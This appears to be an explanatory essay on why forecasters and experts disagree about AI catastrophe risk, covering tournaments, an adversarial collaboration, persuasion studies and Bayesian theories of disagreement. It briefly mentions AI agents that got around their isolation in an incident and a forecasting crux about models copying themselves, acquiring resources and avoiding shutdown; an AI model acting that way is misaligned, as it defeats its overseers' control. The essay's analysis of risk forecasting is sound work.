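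Language models' estimates are unlikely to resolve the disagreement. In November, Kauk asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk may wrongly conclude that people agree about it.

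### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade one another. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered up to 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about the rest of the century.

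The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. In the third stage they joined mixed teams, and in the last they read another team's summary of its reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout.

The institute paid participants for accurate forecasts on questions it could check within a few years. It could not do this for forecasts about 2100, so on distant questions it rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This encourages people to understand opposing views, but it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions rather than of the future. The institute also rewarded written explanations that helped others forecast better.

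At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% and the AI experts' was 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Journalists sometimes report only one group's figure. IDM, for example, gives the tournament's estimate of extinction risk from AI as near 3%, which is the experts' median. Individual answers varied far more than the medians. With seven answers of zero left out, the middle 90% of extinction estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

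Few participants, even the most active, changed their minds much, and the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of about eight. They had spent months on the questions, had read each other's arguments and stood to earn money by persuading others, so a lack of contact with the other side can't explain their disagreement.

### Scoring the forecasts

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on four measures of AI progress, and the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters':

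| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on the MMLU exam | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

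All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to a single surprise, which favours the experts' picture of AI progress by perhaps between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be correct only if the outcomes were independent.

On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts did worse. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. The experts may have expected technology in general to change faster than the superforecasters did, which would have made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

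The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions. Both easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Participants' accuracy had no clear relationship to their views on long-run risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. However, 38 questions may have been too few to detect a weak relationship.

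The track record therefore cannot settle whose prior about catastrophe is better. A forecast of AI catastrophe combines the chance that powerful AI arrives with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe, and the scored questions concern only the first. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and a 0.76% chance of wiping out humanity if it did. If the surprises of 2025 made her certain that it would arrive, her estimate would rise only to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%.

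The absence of an extinction between 2022 and 2025 doesn't help show which group is right either. If each group had spread its risk evenly over the years to 2100, the experts would have put the chance of no extinction in those three years at about 99.9%, and the superforecasters at about 99.99%. A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence of how well someone judges tiny risks, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued.

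More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. An affirmation would therefore favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 9, while the lack of one would favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.1.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. A model reached three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. In 2025, a quarter of the panel's experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved using AI in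 November 2026.

People who expected slow progress should therefore give more weight to rapid progress and revise their estimates of risk. If someone accepts the LEAP experts' figures for the risk of catastrophe by 2100, 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and treats slow and rapid progress as the only possibilities, then raising her probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50% would raise her overall risk from 2.8% to 6%. This increase is substantial, but much smaller than the differences between people who disagree about what powerful AI would do.

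### The reasons people give

In the 2026 LEAP survey, superforecasters' median estimate was a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, higher than the experts' 62%. The written explanations suggest that much of the disagreement about AI risk concerns what happens after a smaller disaster. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. But some expected warning events to lead governments to act before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, while others did not.

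This disagreement is partly testable. The experts and superforecasters gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. People who doubted that governments would respond strongly to small disasters should become less worried if governments do.

One of Hanania's readers points out that some optimists may give low estimates of AI risk because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. It would then be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason not to restrict it.

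*Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 study, examined arguments about AI risk made by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. The researchers used several language models to break the guests' reasoning into definitions, factual claims, causal claims and moral judgements, then compared the reasoning of those who feared AI with that of those who welcomed it. The two sides differed little in their moral values. On existential risk, the main disagreement was between those who thought engineers could design an advanced AI to behave as intended and correct it when it didn't, and those who thought complex systems develop behaviour that nobody planned and that people may be unable to predict.

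That difference could help explain why people draw opposite lessons from the same incident. Someone who thinks engineers control what they design would see a rogue agent as a fault to repair, while someone who thinks important behaviour emerges unplanned would see it as a sign of more surprises. The podcast guests in the study are not typical experts, and the reasons people give in public may not be what originally convinced them. But the LEAP explanations, which come from a different group, also point to disagreements about cause and effect.

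### Belief and plausibility

Most surveys ask for a single probability, which mixes what people know with their guesses about the rest. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that policymakers also ask for belief, which is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

Lohn gives the example of a person who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so her belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Two sides are blank, so at most four can have stars, and the plausibility of a star is 4/6. If she assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, her probability is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility represents her ignorance of the hidden sides.

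For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and probability is C/(C + N). Two people whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 can then have the same belief:

| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
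| Worrier | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the doubter and the worrier agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. The worrier's estimate of 25% is also much less stable than the doubter's. If both moved another 0.15 percentage points from ignorance to N, the worrier's probability would fall to about 14%, while the doubter's would stay at about 0.1%. Lohn shows only that real disputes could take this form. Based on the reasons that doubters and worriers gave in the 2023 project, he thinks they probably also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe.

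The distinction between ignorance and confidence in safety affects how analysts should combine experts' opinions. Suppose two independent experts assign 15% and 20% belief to a catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, their opinions reinforce each other, and the combined belief is 32%. If the remainder is belief in safety, the combined belief in catastrophe is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used. If the experts have merely read the same articles, neither adds new evidence, and Lohn recommends a method closer to averaging. Most surveys don't ask what the remainder means, so their results don't show which calculation is right.

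The range of answers across a survey's respondents shows how much they disagree. The middle half of AI researchers in 2024 gave answers from 1% to 25%, but each of them might have been quite sure of their own figure. Measuring how unsure each person is requires asking them for a range as well.

Lohn accepts that belief and plausibility are also attempts to quantify something nobody knows, and that experts have had less practice estimating them than probabilities. The methods for combining them can also give paradoxical results. A government weighing the cost of a precaution still needs some idea of how likely the disaster is, and Lohn recommends asking for belief and plausibility in addition to a probability.

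## Attempts to change minds by argument

Few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament. Critics suggested that the superforecasters might never have heard the best arguments for worrying about AI, or might have had too many other questions to answer. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tried again with a smaller group that discussed only AI. They called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

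The 11 doubters were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI this century below 1% in the tournament. The 11 worriers were AI safety researchers and others who knew the field well. Over eight weeks the median doubter spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31. The doubters read essays setting out the case for worry and questioned specialists from organisations including DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

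By the end, their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had barely moved:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubters | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Worriers | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

It is hard to say that the doubters became more worried, because their median rose but their mean fell. The change among the worriers looks more like persuasion, since six lowered their estimates and none raised them, but only one of the six gave a reason that the discussions could easily have supplied, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Three said that governments and public figures had begun to take the danger seriously, and one of these went from 60% to 30%. GPT-4 had just come out, and AI was in the news. The project had no control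 group that followed the news without debating, which would have shown how much of the worriers' five-point fall came from argument.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides did not understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about something more fundamental than AI.

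### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the project, participants wrote down what they thought were the three best arguments on each side. The worriers gave much the same arguments for doubt as the doubters did, namely that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. The doubters likewise knew that the worriers feared rapid progress, the difficulty of controlling an AI's goals, and competition that makes developers careless.

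But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum noticed that the doubters' version of the worriers' case left out an important argument, that survival would require many things to go right. The worriers had put it first on their own list. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people may be able to summarise an argument without understanding it deeply. They call their evidence against misunderstanding moderate in one part of their report and strong in another, and "moderate" seems right.

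The doubters who took part were probably also harder to persuade than other thoughtful people. They had already heard and rejected some of the arguments, and had kept to their low estimates throughout the 2022 tournament.

### The search for a crux

If the two sides disagreed mainly about what would happen by 2030, some event in the next few years should bring their estimates closer. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidate cruxes. For the most promising ones, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of a catastrophe if it happened. The researchers then calculated what probability of catastrophe each person should assign if the event did not happen.

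The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models had three abilities: making workable plans to copy themselves, acquiring the resources they needed, and avoiding shutdown outside a controlled environment. The median worrier gave this a 25% chance and the median doubter 1%. To show its effect, the researchers ranked every pairing of a doubter with a worrier by how much the answer would reduce their disagreement. These are the estimates of catastrophe from the pair in the middle:

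| | Doubter | Worrier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would widen the gap between this pair. The gap would narrow only if evaluators found nothing, because the worrier would then be somewhat reassured. The doubter gave a positive finding a 15% chance and the worrier gave it 31.5%. If the chance is about 22%, between their two estimates, the expected gap is 21.7 points, only one point smaller than before. On the researchers' measure, which uses logarithms, the crux would remove 5.35% of the disagreement, and no other question would remove more.

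The figure is so small because of the conservation of expected evidence, which means that the worrier cannot expect her own estimate to fall. With her 31.5% probability of a positive finding, the expected gap is therefore still 22.7 points. Only someone who thinks a positive finding is less likely than she does can expect the gap to close. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if a question existed that would greatly reduce two people's disagreement, they would already disagree less.

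Some other doubters would have reacted more strongly to a positive finding. The doubters' median estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1%, and one person's would have risen from 0.02% to 5%. The worriers disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Five would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points, but one would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that an AI that openly displayed such abilities in a test would probably share human goals.

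The most informative question for each side was about its own people. For the doubters, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more by 2030. For the worriers, it was whether at least three of five named researchers who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend would halve their estimates. If they did, the median worrier's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median doubter's would not change.

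### The cruxes in December 2026

The question about evaluators runs until the end of 2030, so the lack of a finding does not yet count as a "no". A "yes" requires a finding that models can copy themselves, obtain what they need to keep running and resist being shut down. The July attack on Hugging Face is relevant to parts of this, since OpenAI's agents got around their isolation, but it is not a finding that models can do all three.

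Even a clear test result might not settle the disagreement, because the evaluators set their own standard for success. If they disagree, a panel has to decide what most of them believe. One doubter thought safety organisations had strong incentives to announce that models had met the criteria. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong found the wording confusing, and thought one version of the test would be much harder than the others for models that run on specialised hardware, and would require the equivalent of a team of engineers.

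Another of the 2023 cruxes was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of several famous mathematical problems. This appears to have happened already, with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The median doubter had given it a 20% chance and the median worrier 10%. Neither side expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The worriers' median estimate would be 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, and the doubters' would be 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. By the participants' own figures, then, a major advance in AI should have left their disagreement roughly unchanged.

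### Near agreement over a thousand years

The two sides agreed that very capable AI was coming. The median doubter gave a 90% chance, and the median worrier 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. They also gave similar chances of something going badly wrong because of AI over the next thousand years, counting outcomes less severe than extinction, but they differed about when:

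| First bad outcome | Doubters | Worriers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so the columns need not add up to 100%.)

The median worrier expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median doubter by 2450. Three doubters answered "never". The doubters thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They gave that last possibility a 20% chance this century, and the worriers gave it 4%.

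The agreement is partly a result of adding different outcomes together. The doubters gave a slightly higher median probability than the worriers, 4% compared with 2%, that people would misuse AI in ways that badly reduced human well-being by 2100. But the doubters' median for AI intentionally causing human extinction by then was 0.02%, while the worriers' was 12%. The gap was still large when the outcome did not require extinction. For a disaster in which AI killed more than 60% of humanity within five years, the doubters' median was 1% and the worriers' was 32%.

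Some doubters still found their own estimates alarming. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, because both were far too high. So people can continue to disagree widely about the probability and still agree on much of what governments should do.

### Different starting points

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The doubters started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they found it extraordinary to claim that AI would soon end a species that had lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The worriers started from what humans had done to other large mammals. For them, the extraordinary claim was that people would go on thriving beside something more intelligent than themselves.

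These starting points lead to opposite calculations. A doubter lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. Four such things, each with an independent 50% chance, give about a 6% chance of extinction. A worrier instead lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and with four of those at the same odds, the chance of extinction is about 94%. One worrier in the project called these habits "default-success" and "default-failure". Multiplying is correct in both cases, so more careful arithmetic would not resolve the disagreement.

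The worriers also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about whether this counted against them. One suggested that people who predict a break with the past have to explain why it will happen, whereas their opponents can point to the record. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whoever makes them. This reader added that if such an argument fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records, that is a very strong sign that it isn't good enough.

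The reply has some merit, but the project had picked its doubters partly for their low estimates, so their failure to change those estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been chosen at random. A third reader asked whether the worriers also trust long arguments on other subjects, which the project did not test. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

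### An evening at Harvard

People who know less about the subject seem easier to persuade. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

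People estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints. The overall change was smaller than this, since the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same range.

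The changes varied with how much people said they had known about the subject beforehand (the table omits one person who had known nothing):

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

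We would expect this pattern if people were weighing the arguments sensibly, because someone who has already taken an argument into account should not change their estimate on hearing it again. But we would also expect it if newcomers were more impressionable, and the evidence about experts consists of two people out of ten who lowered their estimates.

The event is weak evidence for other reasons too. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it started was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. There was no control group, such as people who attended a talk by a sceptic. One of the two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness they were measuring, and the other ran the conversation. People answered straight after hearing him, when some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody checked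 whether the change lasted. Kestin and Soares acknowledge several of these problems, including the self-selected audience and the social pressure. They asked about familiarity only after the event, so the talk may have affected how much people thought they had known.

### Persuasion on other subjects

Controlled experiments show that argument can change minds quickly on some disputed subjects. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that home-made cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two AI systems argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In others, one AI adviser argued for an answer picked at random. A session took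 about 11 minutes.

The debates raised the judges' accuracy from 63% to 70%, while the single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61% to 60%. The adviser changed many answers despite this small average effect. When it argued for the truth against judges who had started out wrong, it changed about three-quarters of their answers. It also persuaded roughly half of the judges who had started out right to give up the correct answer when it argued for a falsehood. Judges were less likely to be misled in the debates, but those who began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer still gave it up in a third of them.

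These judges may not have been strongly attached to the particular claims. The mainstream and sceptical groups were almost equally accurate at the start (64% and 62%), so their general outlook on the pandemic seems to have made little difference to their first answers. People change their minds more easily about a specific question, such as one about cloth masks, than about whether to trust health authorities.

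Earlier experiments tried argument on conspiracy theories, a harder test because many people assume that believers ignore evidence. Conversations with an AI that addressed each person's own reasons reduced belief substantially and durably. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that this works even when people think they are talking to a human. Here, too, the AI had established facts to present.

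Scientists who work with their opponents report more mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said their joint studies had shown when each side's theory held. The participants in the 2023 project could not run a comparable experiment on AI catastrophe.

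Part of the contrast with the AI dispute comes from people's starting probabilities. Someone who goes from 30% to 70% confident in a claim has multiplied its odds by 5.4. The same factor would take a doubter from 0.1% to only 0.54%, and reaching 20% would take a factor of 250. The rise in the mean at Harvard corresponds to a factor of about 1.3, and the worriers' odds fell by roughly the same factor when they moved from 25% to 20%. The doubters' median moved by a factor of 1.2.

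Argument can change minds within minutes when people are unsure and someone can check the facts. It had little effect on the 2023 participants, who had mostly formed their views already and could not check what they disagreed about.

### What these studies cannot separate

The 2023 result has several possible explanations. The participants may have responded correctly to weak evidence, since Rosenberg and colleagues note that people learn little about the future of AI from reading one another's comments. They may have been loyal to their own group. Or the doubters may have given almost no weight to any argument with many steps, however good it was.

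The finding that each side would follow its own experts could reflect loyalty, but someone may also reasonably think that if the people whose judgement she trusts have changed their minds, they must have seen something important. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, though both would produce the same forecasts, so the finding does not show which is right.

Experiments with AI systems can test the influence of the speaker more directly. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* reports that people who thought they had debated an AI were more likely to move towards their opponent's position than people who thought they had debated a human, with odds about 37% higher. People may be less defensive with a machine, or those who agreed may have been more inclined to guess that their opponent was an AI. The experiment did not randomly assign people's beliefs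 about their opponent, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

A researcher could separate some of these causes in the AI dispute by giving doubters the same argument for worry under different names. A random half would be told that a superforecaster wrote it, and the rest that a safety researcher did. If the supposed author made a large difference to their response, trust or loyalty would be one of the causes. Testing the same people on long arguments about unrelated subjects would show whether they distrust such arguments in general or only when the conclusion is that AI could kill everyone.

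## Why differing priors can persist among reasonable people

The participants in the 2023 project knew each other's estimates and could summarise each other's arguments, yet their estimates stayed far apart. This does not by itself show that at least one side was being unreasonable. A famous theorem seems to imply otherwise, but it depends on conditions that the AI dispute does not meet.

### Aumann's theorem

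In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have seen different evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

In one of Aumann's examples, two people start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, and each tosses it once in private. One sees heads, so by Laplace's rule she gives heads a 2/3 chance on the next toss. The other sees tails and gives heads 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

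Two people can know each other's probability for a claim and still disagree. Suppose a card numbered from 1 to 4 lies face down, and the claim is that it is a 1 or a 4. Carla learns only whether the number is in the lower or the upper half, and Dan learns only whether it is a 4. The card is a 1, so Carla gives the claim a probability of 1/2, while Dan, who has ruled out the 4, gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's figure. But Dan can't be sure that Carla knows his, because he thinks the card might be a 3, and in that case she would not know whether his figure was 1/3 or 1.

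If they announce their figures in turn, they will agree. Carla learns from Dan's 1/3 that the card is not a 4. She still says 1/2, so Dan learns that it is not a 3, because if it were, she would now be sure the claim was false. Dan then moves to 1/2 as well.

People in the AI dispute have been announcing their figures for years, so some other condition for agreement must fail. One is trust in the other person's reasoning. Aumann noted that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors, such as ignoring unpleasant information. A figure also reveals little about the evidence behind it. Starting from a uniform prior over a coin's bias, someone who has seen one head in one toss and someone who has seen three heads in four tosses both give heads a probability of 2/3. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* similarly complains that a critic who accused a book's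 authors of overconfidence knew almost nothing about the experiences and priors behind their pessimism. In theory, further rounds of announcements would reveal the missing information, but only if everyone could calculate what each figure implied.

The most doubtful condition is the common prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann thought his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree. But their suspicions of error could also explain the disagreement. Critics such as the economists Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul do not accept that rationality requires a common prior, and subjective Bayesians would agree with them.

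### Hanson's argument about the origins of priors

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (Hanson, 2006) argues that people with different priors must disagree about how they came to have them. Suppose Ana and Ben are siblings with the same information. Ana puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 20%, only because she inherited a gene for optimism and he inherited one for pessimism. Both accept that each could just as easily have inherited the other's gene, and that their genes have nothing to do with how dangerous AI is.

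Hanson asks Ben to imagine a standpoint from which he doesn't yet know who received which prior. If q is his probability from that standpoint, p is his actual prior and E is any event, Hanson's consistency condition is:

q(E given the priors everyone received) = p(E)

Hanson calls this condition pre-rationality. Since the genes are unrelated to AI, q should be the same whichever sibling inherited the pessimism. But if the siblings' genes had been swapped, Ben's prior would have been 0.1%, and the condition would require q to be 0.1% too. To keep his 20%, Ben must believe that he would have been born a pessimist only if AI really were more dangerous, and that Ana's prior is no further evidence about the danger once he knows his own.

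Hanson makes the same point about culture. Children copy the adults around them, but they do not seem to choose those with the most accurate beliefs. His argument implies that people should discount any influence that temperament or the company they happened to keep has had on their estimates of AI risk. It gives no reason to discount what they have learned. If Ben has studied how AI systems behave and Ana hasn't, they differ in information.

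One reply is that people can judge the origin of their priors only by using beliefs they already have, so they cannot be required to give up every belief that an imperfect process produced. This is right, and Hanson does not assume that everyone would share the same q. But it gives Ben no reason to prefer his own prior once he accepts that he got it by chance. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls Hanson's argument "not clearly right", but says it would strongly support common priors if it were right. Few researchers seem to have pursued the argument. In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, written twelve years after his original paper appeared, Hanson counted 17 citations of that paper.

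Even if Ana and Ben accept the argument, they still have to decide which prior to share. Averaging their probabilities gives about 10%, while averaging their log odds and converting back to a probability gives about 1.6%. They could therefore agree to compromise and still disagree by a factor of about six on what the compromise should be.

### What shared evidence can do

Another theorem concerns people who have different priors but see the same evidence. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* describes two people watching a series of coin tosses. At first, one gives heads an 11% chance and the other gives it 89%. After n tosses, the gap between their forecasts is 7/(n + 9), or about 6 percentage points after 100 tosses and 1 point after 600.

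David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Under certain conditions, two people should each be certain that their probabilities for all future events will converge. Both must see the same evidence, which must keep accumulating and eventually settle every question at issue. They must also satisfy absolute continuity, which Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain as agreeing on which events are possible. If one person gives an event a probability of exactly zero, the other must too.

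The theorem puts no limit on how long agreement can take. This is a bigger problem for Ana and Ben than prior probabilities of zero, since both think an AI catastrophe is possible. People can toss a coin as often as they like, and each toss gives direct evidence about its bias. But an existential catastrophe can happen only once, and the observation that settled the question might come too late for anyone to use.

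*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2021) shows that no finite amount of shared evidence guarantees that rational people will resolve their disagreements. Even endless evidence guarantees this only if absolute continuity holds. Nielsen and Stewart see no reason why rationality should require absolute continuity. It assumes a good deal of agreement from the start, and when there are infinitely many possibilities, people may have to give some of them probability zero.

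They also worked out what happens when absolute continuity holds only in part. Suppose a fraction δ of Ben's prior fits within what Ana thinks possible, and the rest is on something to which she gives zero probability. If the two share all the evidence, Ben should give probability δ to their views converging and 1 − δ to their ending up as far apart as probabilities can be.

This matters less for the AI dispute than it might seem. Suppose Ana spreads her belief smoothly over every possible bias of a coin, so she gives zero probability to its being exactly fair, while Ben gives exact fairness 30%. Here δ is 70%. If the coin is fair, Ben will become increasingly confident that it is, while Ana will continue to give that zero probability. Their forecasts for the next toss will still converge on 50%. They will disagree permanently only about whether the coin is exactly fair, which no finite number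 of tosses could settle. The limits of the evidence matter more for a question such as whether AI will kill everyone by 2100, because a limited amount of evidence can leave people's estimates apart or move them further apart.

### How one incident can divide people

Nielsen and Stewart illustrate this with an election between two parties. Two polling experts learn which candidate each party has chosen, and both apply Bayes' rule correctly. The first expert thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate, so she lowers her estimate of that party's chance of winning from 42% to 33%. The second thinks it has picked its stronger one, so that expert's estimate rises from 58% to 67%.

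An AI incident can have the same effect if people disagree about how society will respond. Suppose everyone agrees that a serious incident is 50% likely in the next few years, and that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if there is none. They also agree that after an incident the risk is 5% if society responds well and 40% if it does not. They differ only in how likely they think a good response is:

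| Confidence in a good response | Risk before | Risk after an incident | Risk if there is no incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14% | 8.5% | 20% |
| 57% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 28% | 36.5% | 20% |

After an incident, the estimate of the person in the top row is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. Before the incident, her estimate was halfway between 8.5% and 20%, or about 14%. The incident lowers her estimate and raises that of the person in the bottom row, so the gap between them doubles from 14 percentage points to 28. The incident has a likelihood ratio of about 0.56 for her and about 1.5 for him. Nielsen and Stewart show that evidence drives two people apart exactly when the ratio is below 1 for the one with the lower estimate and above 1 for the other.

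The incidents of 2026 could have divided people in this way without anyone reasoning badly. In this example, a period without an incident would have brought everyone to 20%. The division after an incident need not last, because once people see whether society responds, they should all move to 5% or all move to 40%, provided they agree on what counts as a good response.

Psychologists once took this kind of divergence as proof of irrationality. In a 1979 experiment, people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime read the same conflicting studies, and both sides became more convinced of their views. In *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern found that such results can be consistent with Bayes' rule and were relatively common in simulations of one class of Bayesian models. The divergence can therefore be rational, though this does not show that the people in the experiment were.

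People can also disagree about whether a source is biased. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that this is enough to sustain disagreement between Bayesians. Suppose an AI company warns that its new model is dangerous. An honest company would give this warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 20% if it were harmless. A company looking for publicity would give it 90% of the time in either case. For someone who is 90% sure the company is honest, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. For someone who is 90% sure it wants publicity, the ratio is only 1.07. More warnings of the same kind would do little to persuade the second person.

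Bayesian models can't justify every kind of polarisation. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's beliefs often drift in directions they could have predicted, which violates the conservation of expected evidence. If someone joins a group worried about AI and can foresee that a year with them will double her estimate of the risk, she should either raise it now or plan to discount some of what persuades her later. The same applies to someone who joins a group of doubters.

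### How far to trust an argument

Most of the case for an AI catastrophe consists of arguments, and an argument can move people only as far as they trust it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain this with a report that puts the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the probability a reader needs is:

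P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report gives an argument that the probability of a disaster is one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is flawed, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the disaster happens. Her estimate is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

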